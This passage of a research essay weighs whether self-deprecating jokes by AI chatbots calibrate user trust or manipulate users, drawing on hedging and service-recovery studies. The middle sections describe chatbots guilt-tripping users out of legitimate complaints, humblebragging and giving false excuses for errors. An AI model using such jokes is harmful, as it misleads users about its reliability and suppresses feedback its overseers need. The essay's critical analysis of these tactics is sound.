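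The assistant doesn't have to identify which individual answers are wrong, either. One version gets 95 percent of art history questions right but only 55 percent of questions about opening hours, with equal numbers of each. If it jokes in every answer about hours, 45 percent of the answers with jokes are wrong, against 5 percent of the rest. Rejecting every answer with a joke would lower the number of good decisions from 75 to 70 out of 100, but checking those answers would catch 90 percent of the errors. The drawback is that the assistant would make fun of itself in half of its replies.

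### How often a warning can appear

Users may stop paying attention to a warning they see constantly. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, cite an experiment in which people kept overrelying on a machine even though a reliability indicator was always on display. In their own experiment, people had to type the distorted characters in 60 images or hand each image to an AI that could read about half of them. Sometimes the screen showed how confident the AI was. When this cue appeared at random, people chose worse as it became rarer. Showing fewer cues had little effect on how well people chose when a second system predicted what each person would do and showed the cue only where it was likely to improve the choice.

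That result concerns reliance, and it supports using a few well-timed jokes rather than many careless ones. But the cue was a confidence score, which could either encourage or discourage people from using the AI, while a self-deprecating joke can only discourage them.

Rathi and colleagues found something similar in ordinary language. When they prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, 59 percent of its expressions in Japanese were weak, such as "I think", compared with about 4 percent in English. They then asked bilingual speakers whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question or look it up. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging did not protect them. People learn to discount Japanese hedges over a lifetime rather than an afternoon with a chatbot, but they would probably learn to discount a joke in every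 reply in much the same way.

### Why not just say "I'm not sure"?

The main objection to this view is that a plain statement of uncertainty gives the same warning more clearly. A user who reads "I'm not sure about Mondays, so check the museum's page" learns which claim is doubtful and how to check it, without having to interpret a joke.

Plain statements also have experimental support. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could look up anything they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

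| Participants' accuracy | No AI | AI without hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent. Judging by the separate figures for right and wrong answers, most of the benefit seems to have come from less overreliance. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. This may favor self-deprecating jokes, which are nearly always in the first person. But the people with no AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

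Kim and colleagues added hedges to answers at random, so people couldn't learn from them which answers were wrong. Yet people became more accurate. The most likely explanation is that the hedges prompted them to check. People shown first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. A badly placed warning can therefore still help if checking is easy and errors are common, and so could a badly placed joke if it also made people check.

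But a joke is harder to interpret than a hedge. Kim and colleagues asked the participants who had seen hedges why the AI expressed uncertainty, and 102 of the 186 said it had trouble with that particular question. A few gave other reasons, such as wanting "to appear more human". Many more people would presumably explain a joke as an attempt to seem human, since assistants' jokes usually have more to do with personality than with accuracy.

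Designers can also adjust how much confidence plain language expresses. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88 percent when it began with "I'm sure it's". Nobody knows how often they would rely on an answer that came with "I apparently skipped the sign on the door", and that might depend on the user's sense of humor.

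Supporters of jokes have two decent replies, one of which comes from research on how people convey doubt to each other. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that machines need to imitate human ways of speaking to some degree if people are to understand their uncertainty intuitively. Joking about one's ignorance is a human way of speaking, but so is saying "I think", so the argument supports plain hedges as well as jokes.

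The other reply is stronger. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant called it "very non-committal". A developer worried about losing users may therefore remove hedges. The self-mocking shopping chatbot, by contrast, made people more willing to come back, so a joke might produce the same caution with less loss of willingness to use the system. But caution and reluctance may come from the same drop in trust, in which case a joke that restores goodwill would also restore overreliance.

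Combining the joke with a plain warning would avoid some of this. The assistant could write, "I'm not sure about Mondays. I've never seen the sign on the door." The first sentence gives the warning and the joke draws attention to it. The extra words carry a small risk. UC Irvine (2025) describes research in which people had more confidence in longer explanations even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The researchers tested explanations, though, and one short joke may be harmless.

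### What newer experiments found

Later results on expressed uncertainty are less encouraging than Kim and colleagues'. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers compared ordinary advice with three modified versions. One added a standard disclaimer, one highlighted the words the model was unsure of, and one left out the final answer so that people had to work it out.

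The disclaimer did best on the logic questions. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, it raised the share who rejected wrong advice from 44 to 56 percent and the share who accepted right advice from 66 to 71 percent. The combined improvement was statistically significant. Highlighting also helped people reject wrong advice, but acceptance of right advice fell from 66 to 52 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three versions improved appropriate reliance on the jar estimates.

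Oddly, an identical disclaimer on every answer improved people's judgment of individual answers. Like the random hedges, it must have worked by making people think again about questions they had already attempted themselves. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last with long use, because people learn to ignore repeated warnings. If jokes stay effective for longer than disclaimers, that would be an argument for them, but one session with four questions can't show whether they do.

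More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions like those Kim and colleagues used. The AI's uncertainty appeared as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on individual words. None of these displays made people more accurate. Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. With scores for each step, people searched the web on 25 percent of questions instead of 34 percent, and clicked the AI's links on 32 percent instead of 56 percent.

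People who saw the step-by-step scores seem to have used them in place of checking. Jokes could have the same effect, because an assistant that is open about its flaws may seem to have already caught the mistakes that matter.

People's ratings of their own reliance add little evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their reliance on an AI at 33.4 on a scale from 10 to 50 when it explained its uncertainty and at 32.0 when it explained nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, they felt more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain.

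None of these experiments on expressed uncertainty included a joke. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors, and none of those tested humor. The closest one varied how polite a chatbot was. A fairly simple experiment could test this by putting the same warning on the same answers, with and without a joke, and counting how many errors people catch and how many right answers they reject.

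### Jokes about limits that models no longer have

A joke about a model's limits can be an accurate warning when someone writes it and misleading two years later. One example of an unrealistic expectation that Bo and colleagues gave in 2024 was the belief that language models must be good at mathematics because they are computers. An assistant that called itself "the only computer that can't add" was warning users accurately at the time. The strongest models now do research-level mathematics, so the same joke encourages people to reject correct answers.

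A joke that makes users too doubtful can do a lot of harm because the model is so often right. Suppose an assistant gets 97 of 100 mathematics questions right. A user who accepts every answer makes 97 good decisions. A user who rejects half of the answers at random because of the joke makes only 50, and someone who redoes every sum by hand loses the time the assistant was supposed to save. Researchers have paid less attention to underreliance than to overreliance, although *The Decision to Verify* argues that it can do as much harm.

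He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, hoped to teach people when to trust an AI by showing them its mistakes. They asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with the AI's help. Some first worked through eight practice reviews, in which the AI's advice was sometimes wrong, and learned after each one whether it had been right. These people relied on the AI less but were no better at judging when to rely on it, and those who saw its weaknesses early tended to underestimate it. A joke about a weakness the AI no longer has gives people even less to go on than these real mistakes did.

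A joke about arithmetic may still suit a small, cheap model that does make such errors, so whether a joke is accurate depends on the particular model behind the assistant. Developers would need to compare their jokes with current error rates whenever they change the model or give it new tools. That is harder when the model writes its own jokes, because it has probably learned from years of text that makes fun of older chatbots. Jokes about missing information should stay accurate longer than jokes about missing skill. An assistant can't know that a museum closed early today unless somebody has put that online, however good it becomes at mathematics.

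## The view that self-mockery disarms criticism and manipulates users

Critics of self-deprecating AI systems agree with the designers that a joke can calm an annoyed user, and they object to it for that reason. Some annoyance after an error is useful, because it prompts people to complain, check the next answer or switch to something better. A joke can remove that annoyance without making the system any more reliable.

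The full argument has four steps:

1. A joke about an error makes users feel better about the error.
2. The joke gives them no better grounds for trusting the machine.
3. The developer gains from the change, because contented users complain less and come back.
4. Changing people's feelings in this way is manipulation.

Users of the shopping chatbot were more satisfied and more willing to use it again when it joked, which supports the first and third steps of the argument. Neither step is damaging by itself. Shops train their staff to be polite because it is profitable, and customers don't mind. The argument depends on whether the joke gives users no useful information and whether "manipulation" is the right word for its effect on them.

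### Jokes that make an admission harder to believe

The second step of the argument seems wrong about some jokes. If an assistant jokes that it has never seen this year's opening hours, it admits a real limit that a traveler can act on. Critics can cite research on human speakers suggesting that people believe an admission less when it comes with a joke.

Bitterly and Schweitzer (2019), in *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures*, asked people to imagine a job interview in which the manager asks about the candidate's greatest weakness. In one experiment, a would-be chef admitted that his food lacked seasoning when he cooked in a rush. He then added either "It's hard when there's never enough time" or the same sentence with "thyme". Participants rated his competence and estimated how well he could season food. Bitterly and Schweitzer reversed that estimate to measure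 how true the admission seemed. They repeated the test with other weaknesses and puns, and about 1,300 people took part in the three experiments.

| Admitted weakness (ratings from 1 to 7) | Seemed true: plain | Seemed true: with joke | Competence: plain | Competence: with joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef who underseasons food | 4.20 | 3.22 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Chef who can't make Italian food | 5.69 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
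| Architect who struggles with geometry | 4.96 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.38 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, even for the architect, who needs geometry for the job. Bitterly and Schweitzer's explanation is that when someone jokes, listeners suppose he wants to amuse them more than inform them, so they also discount the serious sentences around the joke. This discounting accounted for nearly all of the gain in perceived competence in the seasoning experiment and about half in the Italian food experiment.

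One weakness of the measure is that participants might have rated the joking candidate's cooking higher simply because they liked him more, not because they doubted his honesty. Either way, they judged a flaw he had told them about to be less serious.

The same effect in an assistant would undermine the idea of using jokes as warnings. Even in the compromise of pairing a joke with a plain warning ("I'm not sure about Mondays. I've never seen the sign on the door."), the joke could weaken the warning. A correction is safer because the traveler has already read the museum's own page and doesn't need to take the assistant's word for anything. The danger is greatest when the user can't check the admission. But these experiments were about people, and job candidates have an obvious reason to play down their faults. The experiments also measured impressions and willingness to hire, which differ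 greatly from reliance on a machine's answers.

### Two accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the fourth step is more plausible on some accounts than on others. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly influences a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, so people can take them into account.

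Self-mockery may affect users without their noticing, even if, as its defenders reply, an obvious joke hides nothing. Susser and colleagues discuss a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level to get people to choose it. They consider this plausibly manipulative, even though everyone can see the food, because it is meant to work without diners noticing. They add that it might still be justified. Similarly, the traveler sees the joke about the door sign but may not notice that they no longer feel like checking the restaurant's hours.

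On this account, self-mockery manipulates users only if it changes their decisions, which is a demanding standard for critics to meet. If a joke makes a user more cheerful but they check the AI's answers exactly as before, the joke hasn't manipulated them. Critics therefore can't rely on satisfaction scores and need to show that jokes change what people rely on or whether they complain.

Manipulation can be open on Robert Noggle's account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, he proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone focuses on something less important to the choice.

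On this view, whether a joke is manipulative depends on how annoyed the user ought to be. A traveler who has crossed the city to a closed museum has good reason to be annoyed, so a joke designed to make them forget it looks manipulative. A shopper who is furious about a sleeve length may be overreacting, and a joke could bring their mood closer to what the situation deserves. In Noggle's early version, the standard is what the influencer considers fitting, so designers who honestly believe that users overreact are not manipulating them. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which those designers could still be manipulating users despite their honest belief.

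Defenders also point out that all courtesy affects feelings. "I'm sorry" calms people without making the machine any more accurate, and candidates dress up for interviews although interviewers can learn little about them from one day's clothes. If the four steps are a reason to object to jokes, they seem to be a reason to object to apologies too. The critics' best answer is that an apology treats the error as serious, while a joke treats it as minor, which may be false. That is a good objection to joking about serious errors, but not to joking about minor ones such as a wrong shirt color.

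Shlomo Cohen's broader account of manipulation would let critics keep the fourth step. He counts many of the small influences that ease social awkwardness as manipulation, and these would include a good deal of self-mockery. But he denies that manipulation is typically bad, because people could hardly get along without such a "social lubricant". Critics who adopt his definition can call the joke manipulative, but they need a separate reason to object to it.

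### Three ways a joke can mislead

The critics are more convincing about particular jokes than about jokes in general, and some of the shopping chatbot's lines are good examples.

Some self-deprecating jokes give a false reason for an error. After showing the wrong product, the chatbot apologized for its poor eyesight and wrote that it urgently needed "to buy a better camera". It was a text program with no camera, and it kept getting products wrong because Liu and colleagues wanted participants to see enough of the jokes. A shopper wouldn't believe in the camera but could easily conclude that the chatbot had trouble with colors and start describing them more carefully, which wouldn't have helped. Liu and colleagues cite design guidelines under which a chatbot should explain why it couldn't complete a task, but this one joked instead of explaining.

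An assistant may not be able to tell why it made a mistake, so even a serious explanation can be false. A joke is an especially easy substitute for the missing explanation, because few people expect a joke to be accurate.

Another kind of joke pairs a harmless flaw with a boast. The greeting about having no body to put clothes on continued, "but I certainly know what suits you best!" The chatbot does lack a body, but that has little to do with finding a shirt from a description. The boast was about something that matters to the customer, and it was misleading because the chatbot would usually show several wrong products before the right one.

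Job candidates do something similar when they say their greatest weakness is perfectionism. This is humblebragging, or boasting disguised as modesty. Bitterly and Schweitzer write that such answers may make a candidate seem competent but less warm, and that self-promotion can annoy people and reduce trust. A chatbot's humblebrag may be harder to recognize because having no body is a real limitation. If users miss the boast, it could encourage overreliance, as any other expression of certainty could. If they notice it, the chatbot loses the warmth the joke was meant to add.

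The remaining kind of joke makes complaining feel rude. When shoppers pressed the button that sent "Stupid chatbot!", one possible reply began "Please don't be that mean" and went on to the joke about the chatbot working until it had a fever. In another, the chatbot complained that it worked all day without a salary. A shopper might have pressed the button just because the chatbot had failed again, but the chatbot responded as if the shopper had been cruel to an overworked employee.

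Neither account of manipulation fully fits this case. People usually notice a guilt trip, so calling it hidden influence is hard. Noggle's account fits if the guilt is undeserved. Some philosophers instead describe manipulation as a kind of pressure, in which refusing to go along brings a penalty too mild to count as coercion. Feeling like a bully for reporting a wrong shirt is such a penalty.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the plain chatbot could also scold people who insulted it ("That's not nice"), and shoppers could eventually ask for a human. One participant thought the jokes might teach people to be polite. Teaching politeness is reasonable when someone is merely being abusive, but a customer with the wrong shirt has a legitimate complaint. If guilt keeps that customer quiet, the developer also loses a report of the fault.

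A joke can avoid all of these problems. Suppose the assistant took the museum's hours from an old page and writes: "It's closed on Mondays. I was using last winter's timetable, so check the restaurant's hours too. I'm told it's now June." The traveler gets the right answer, the actual cause of the error and a reason to check the next answer. The second step of the critics' argument is false here, because the reply leaves the traveler better informed about when to trust the assistant. The joke might still weaken the warning, as it did with the job candidates. But it probably weakens an instruction to check less than it would a confession, since the traveler can follow the instruction without judging how unreliable the assistant is about opening hours.

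### When companies joke about their own failures

Studies of human companies support critics in a different way, suggesting that customers often distrust a company that jokes about its own failure. In *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor*, Shin and Levine (2022) ran two experiments with imagined scenarios, set in online retailing and a restaurant. Customers were less inclined to forgive a company that responded with self-deprecating humor, apparently because they thought the company was less honest. The humor damaged perceived honesty more when the failure seemed less benign.

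*The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* (2025) also reports two studies. Self-deprecating humor made customers uncomfortable, which lowered their forgiveness and intention to return, especially when the joke seemed less benign. The two papers are so similar that they may describe some of the same experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The reason for the effect is also uncertain, because the earlier paper attributed it to dishonesty and this one attributes it to discomfort.

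Experiments on company humor that wasn't limited to self-deprecation also found that joking can make people doubt the company. *The bright and dark sides of humorous response to online customer complaint* reports three experiments in which people watched a company answer someone else's complaint. Humor made the company seem less sincere and therefore less trustworthy, but also cooler and more exciting. *How Do Observers React to Companies' Humorous Responses to Online Public Complaints?* (Béal and Grégoire, 2022) similarly found that observers enjoyed the humor but suspected the company's motives.

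*Don't Humor Me!* (Honora, Japutra and Septianto, 2025) suggests that customers who suffered the failure may respond to the joke differently from onlookers, who have less to be angry about. A chatbot's user is normally the person who suffered the failure, with no onlookers to enjoy the joke.

Other research has reported benefits from self-mockery. Kobel and Groeppel-Klein (2021), in *Exploring the effect of humor in service failure situations*, found that it had positive effects on customers in experiments with imagined failures. *Turning Setbacks into Smiles* (2025) surveyed 351 online shoppers in China about a late delivery of sports equipment. The seller replied that it had thought it was "the Flash" of deliveries but had turned into a turtle. The paper links this self-mockery to greater perceived authenticity, trust in the brand and satisfaction. However, everyone read the same reply,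 in which the seller also begged for forgiveness and promised faster delivery, so the survey can't show that the joke worked better than a plain apology.

Self-criticism can also make people less suspicious of a separate message. According to *Too good to be true?*, customers suspect manipulation when employees try to calm them by saying that another company's customers had it worse. The paper advises employees to add intense apologies and criticize themselves, so that they seem less critical of the competitor. This self-criticism needn't be funny, but it is close to what critics fear because it is meant to make another message more persuasive.

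The negative results are a problem for critics as well as designers. If self-mockery makes a company seem dishonest and harder to forgive, it hasn't gained the company any unearned forgiveness, and the first step of the critics' argument fails for those customers. Critics can still say that a joke is manipulative when it works, but evidence that a failed joke irritates people doesn't support that claim. The company studies measured forgiveness, perceived honesty, satisfaction and intentions. They didn't measure whether customers checked the company's next claim, and people who think a company is dishonest might well check more.

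### Can a machine be insincere?

A person who jokes about a mistake is insincere if they don't mean the admission behind the joke. It isn't obvious what a machine would have to do to mean it. The question is easier when people write the chatbot's jokes, because then we can ask whether those people are sincere. If a company has its chatbot joke about its color errors by promising to get new glasses, but has no plan to fix the errors, the company is insincere in the ordinary sense.

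A language model that writes its own jokes is a harder case, since nobody chose the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out versions of an app and keeps those that increase a target such as purchases. The algorithm might end up using tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would call this manipulation in a looser sense, and others could hold that manipulation doesn't require intention.

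Michael Klenk's account of manipulation seems to fit chatbots best. *Rethinking Manipulation* argues that influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to people doesn't explain why the influencer chose it. For example, people manipulate in this sense when they share fake news to show which group they belong to. A model trained on user ratings could fit the same description. If training keeps jokes that raise ratings whether or not they are accurate, the aim of informing users doesn't explain why the model makes them. The model needn't intend anything, and the developer who chose to train it on ratings is responsible for the result.

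Developers can also check transcripts for mismatches between an assistant's jokes about itself and the confidence of its answers, which doesn't require knowing what the assistant feels. If it jokes that it is hopeless with opening hours, then gives a restaurant's hours without expressing doubt, either the joke was an exaggeration or the answer is overconfident.

Users may suspect insincerity whatever the machine does. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments in which making service robots humanlike lowered the perceived sincerity of the salesclerk in persuasion settings. Users may therefore be more suspicious of a joke about eyesight when the robot telling it is trying to sell them glasses.

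### Telling acceptable jokes from manipulative ones

The most direct test is for a developer to show some users a reply with the joke and others the same reply without it, then compare what they understand and do. The joke is acceptable if it improves people's mood and leaves them just as able to say what went wrong, as careful with answers that need checking, and as ready to complain when they have grounds. If they understand less, check less or keep quiet, the joke has misled or pressured them.

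A developer can suppress justified complaints with a self-deprecating joke by accident, so a test for manipulation also has to consider what the developer does after learning of the effect. A developer who knows about it and keeps the joke because satisfaction is high is manipulating users. A developer who never checks may also be at fault. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation can consist of wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it.

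| Joke | What to compare with the joke-free reply | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Last winter's timetable, with advice to check the restaurant | Whether people follow the advice | Acceptable if they follow it as often |
| Needs a better camera | Whether people can say what went wrong | Misleading unless the real cause is also given |
| No body, but "certainly" knows what suits you | How often people accept a wrong product | Manipulative if the developer knows the boast is false and keeps it for sales |
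| Overworked and running a fever | How many people with the wrong product complain | Acceptable in reply to mere abuse, manipulative if used to deter real complaints |
| Skipped the sign on the museum door | Whether people check the restaurant's hours | Depends on the result |

The door-sign joke is the hardest to judge in advance. It follows a correction, contains no boast and doesn't discourage complaints, so judging it requires knowing whether the traveler still checks when the restaurant opens.

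## When a joke after a failure wins forgiveness, and when it backfires

Like the museum assistant's joke about the door sign, most of the machine jokes that researchers have tested come after a failure. Many of the tests are part of research on service recovery, which is how a company or its machine tries to put things right after failing a customer. They usually measure satisfaction or forgiveness by asking people how they feel about the machine's reply, but the tests don't record whether people check its next answer.

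### A chatbot that calls itself "not intelligent at all"

*The Impact of AI's Response Method on Service Recovery Satisfaction* (*Sustainability*, 2023) is the test that best fits the museum case. It reports three experiments with people who had used AI services before.

In the first experiment, 117 people imagined wanting to buy virtual reality glasses. They read a chat in which the shop's chatbot, Xiao Mei, gave a customer wrong answers and the customer was unhappy. One group then saw Xiao Mei simply apologize for not solving the problem and say it hoped to help next time. The other group saw it admit that it had just bragged about solving lots of problems and had been "hit in the face", apparently a literal translation of a Chinese idiom for being proved wrong. The chatbot added, "it is not intelligent at all, I am very sorry".

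The second experiment repeated this with 196 people and a chatbot that sold chocolate. The third compared two kinds of failure, using 209 people who watched a video of a robot in a shopping mall and imagined asking it the way to a store. In the process failure, where the service is delivered badly, the robot needed to hear the store's name five or six times before it led the customer there. In the outcome failure, where customers don't get what they asked for, the robot gave the wrong location and the customer walked there for nothing. After either failure, the customer complained about the robot's intelligence, and the robot replied with a joke or a plain apology much like the chatbot's.

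| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | Plain apology | Self-deprecating joke | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot selling VR glasses | 3.12 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Chatbot selling chocolate | 2.42 | 3.34 | Yes |
| Mall robot, process failure | 4.12 | 4.91 | Yes |
| Mall robot, outcome failure | 4.04 | 4.18 | No |

Where the joke helped, it raised satisfaction by a sizable amount, half to two thirds of the typical spread in people's ratings. But even the joking chatbots scored below the middle of the scale, so people were less dissatisfied rather than pleased. They were also rating the apology, for example whether it was acceptable and met expectations. The researchers treat these ratings as willingness to forgive, although someone can find an apology acceptable and still hold the error against the shop.

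### How confessing incompetence made the AI seem more able

Participants also rated how "competent" and "intelligent" the AI seemed, a measure called perceived intelligence that is much the same as perceived competence. They rated the chatbot that had just called itself unintelligent as more intelligent than the one that had not. In the first experiment, the joke raised satisfaction by 0.73 points. Using separate statistical models, the researchers attributed 0.56 of those points to higher perceived intelligence and 0.42 to the apology seeming more sincere. The two figures add up to more than 0.73 because they overlap.

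The researchers attribute this to the skill that joking takes. A person has to judge the moment and the listener's mood, so a joke that works suggests a quick mind. Customers who see a chatbot joke well may conclude that it is generally capable and will do better next time. They would be wrong about Xiao Mei, because a person wrote the line in advance.

Customers who saw the joke thought better of the chatbot's ability than those who saw a plain apology, even though all they had learned about its ability was that it gave wrong answers. This matters more for trust calibration than the gain in satisfaction. It also counts against using jokes as warnings, because people evidently didn't take "not intelligent at all" at face value. In Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments, job candidates who joked about a weakness benefited in a similar way.

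Higher perceived intelligence isn't always a mistake, though. People who expected a chatbot to be perfect may lose too much trust after its first error. Suppose one of them now expects it to be right 60 percent of the time, and a joke raises that to 70 percent. The new estimate is closer to the truth if the chatbot is really right 80 percent of the time but further from it if the chatbot is right 50 percent of the time, and Xiao Mei would have told the same joke in both cases.

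The evidence for this chain of effects is weaker than the evidence that the joke raised satisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned people to see a joke or a plain apology, but they couldn't randomly assign how intelligent people found the chatbot. People gave all their ratings on one questionnaire after reading one reply, so if the joke put someone in a good mood, that person might have rated everything a little higher.

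Jokes may not be the only response to failure that makes a machine seem more competent. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, describes an online survey that compared three things a robot could do after a failure: apologize, offer compensation or give the customer other options. Only the apology made the robot seem more competent, though a serious apology doesn't change a machine's ability. Xiao Mei's joke may simply have had a stronger version of the same effect.

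### What weakens the result

The two replies differed in more than the joke. The joking chatbot said it was "very sorry" and admitted that it had claimed too much, while the plain one said only that it was sorry and put off any help until next time. A customer could reasonably prefer the joking reply for its fuller admission. To isolate the joke's effect, the researchers would have needed a serious version of the same confession, such as "I said I could solve your problem, and I was wrong. I'm very sorry."

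The study's preliminary test raises a question about whether the joke seems sincere, which is supposed to be part of why it works. In the test, 50 people saw both replies and picked words from a list to describe each one. For the joking reply, 38 people chose "humorous" and 37 chose "self-deprecating", so most recognized the joke, but fewer than a quarter chose "sincere".

All the failures were imaginary, which probably made them easier to forgive. Nobody needed the glasses or walked across the mall to the wrong store. Real customers would have lost time, and some would have been in a hurry.

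The distinction between process and outcome failures is also less clear than it appears in the third experiment. The researchers count giving a customer the wrong information as an outcome failure, and the chatbots in the first two experiments did that. By that definition, the joke worked after outcome failures in the first two experiments but had no effect after one in the third. A likelier explanation is that the third failure was more inconvenient, since a wrong location means a pointless walk, while a wrong answer in a chat wastes a minute.

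Some of the reporting is careless. The second experiment also measured people's sense of power, or how far they feel others listen to them. Among people with a high sense of power, satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the joke and 2.41 with the plain apology. Among those with a low sense of power, it averaged 3.01 and 2.43. The researchers write that people with less power were more forgiving after the plain apology, but their averages show that both groups were more satisfied after the joke.

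One of the journal's reviewers advised rejecting the paper, complaining that it ignored a large body of research on sincere apologies, cited sources that didn't support its claims, and had nothing to do with sustainability. These objections concern the scholarship and the choice of journal, not the data. Another reviewer called the work well structured and well documented. The averages are worth taking seriously, but their explanation needs support from better experiments.

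### A joke compared with a proper apology

In an experiment with a more generous apology, joking worked less well than being courteous. For *Comparing the Effects of Courteous vs. Humorous Apologies for Chatbot Service Recovery*, Seo (2024) asked 138 South Korean adults to imagine that a T-shirt they had ordered a week earlier hadn't arrived and that the store hadn't contacted them. They then typed a question about the delivery into a working chatbot that Seo had built. The chatbot couldn't answer and apologized, courteously to 71 people and humorously to 67.

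| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Courteous apology | Humorous apology |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 3.03 | 2.13 |
| Satisfaction | 2.38 | 1.97 |
| Intention to keep using the chatbot | 3.02 | 2.39 |

The differences in sincerity, satisfaction and intention to keep using the chatbot were all statistically significant. Sincerity seems to explain the other two, because the type of apology made no detectable difference to them once Seo accounted for sincerity.

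Twelve people who tried an early version hadn't rated the two apologies as clearly different, so Seo made them more extreme. The courteous chatbot now apologized in three ways, and the humorous one used emoticons and the Korean equivalent of "haha". Seo describes this humor as lighter in tone rather than as self-deprecating, and people rated it only 3.87 out of 7 for humor. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against laughing while apologizing to a customer for a missing parcel than against a good self-deprecating joke.

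Still, a joke may look good mostly because the apologies companies write are so poor. Xiao Mei's joke seemed more sincere than a single bland sentence, but Seo's humorous apology seemed less sincere than three serious expressions of regret. Liu and colleagues' shopping chatbot also did well against a very terse alternative. A developer who can write a decent apology therefore has less reason to add a joke to it.

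Another explanation Seo offers is that the chatbot's failure followed a late delivery. People were already annoyed with the store when they asked for help, so a failure that might otherwise have seemed trivial felt serious.

### How much the failure costs the customer

Several teams have deliberately varied how serious a failure was. Yuguang Xie and colleagues at Hefei University of Technology ran four chatbot experiments with 1,919 people. According to the Science Says newsletter summary *Humor makes it easier to forgive AI mistakes*, they compared self-deprecating jokes ("My non-brain just froze"), friendly humor and no humor. After a wrong product recommendation, self-deprecating jokes made people up to 48 percent more forgiving, and friendly humor up to 34 percent. In after-sales service, the gains were 26 and 16 percent. These percentages presumably compare average ratings, not the number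 of people who forgave the chatbot.

The advantage of joking was greater when little was at stake, such as when the chatbot recommended the wrong color of sweater. It disappeared when the chatbot refused a refund the customer was owed.

Xie's results seem to contradict *Self-enhancing or self-deprecating*, in which hotel robots did better with self-enhancing humor. But some of the lines may have been similar despite their different labels. One of Xie's friendly lines was "AI needs coffee too, let me try again", which also makes fun of the machine.

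A joke after a failure can also make matters worse, as Hongyan Yang and colleagues found in *Exploring the effect of humor in robot failure* (2022). Nankai University's *The research work of the doctoral student Yang Hongyan, Professor Xu Hong* (2022) reports that customers enjoyed a robot's humorous reply to a minor failure and evaluated the robot more highly, but that after a severe failure, the humor made the robot seem insincere and the evaluations got worse. The university describes the replies only as humorous, so they may not have been self-deprecating. The team compared them with "rational responses", as Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) call them in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*.

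Benign violation theory explains why the severity of a failure should matter so much. It holds that people laugh when something is wrong but also seems harmless. A sweater in the wrong color easily seems harmless, but a refused refund doesn't, so joking about it makes the AI system seem amused by the customer's problem. *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* reports a similar problem for human companies, whose jokes did more damage when they seemed less benign.

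The museum assistant's mistake could seem harmless if the traveler discovers it at home, but serious if they have already wasted a morning going to the museum. The traveler might write "it's closed on Mondays" in either case, so the assistant would have to ask to know which had happened.

Kim, Cha and Jo plan to test severity again, measuring rated trust instead of customer satisfaction. In their experiment, 160 people will sort boxes with a robot in an online warehouse simulator. The robot will make a mild or a serious error and then give an ordinary or a humorous apology, with 40 people in each of the four combinations. They expect humor to help after mild errors and to lose its advantage, or do harm, after serious ones. As of October 2026, they had published the plan but no results.

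Kim, Cha and Jo's design may not show why severity matters. The mild error is a late box and the serious one is a wrong box, so the errors differ in type as well as severity. They will also choose the humorous apology through a survey, which could favor a joke that isn't self-deprecating. They calculate that they need at least 128 people for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and a sample of 160 could easily be too few to detect a small one.

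### What the customer wants and how the machine comes across

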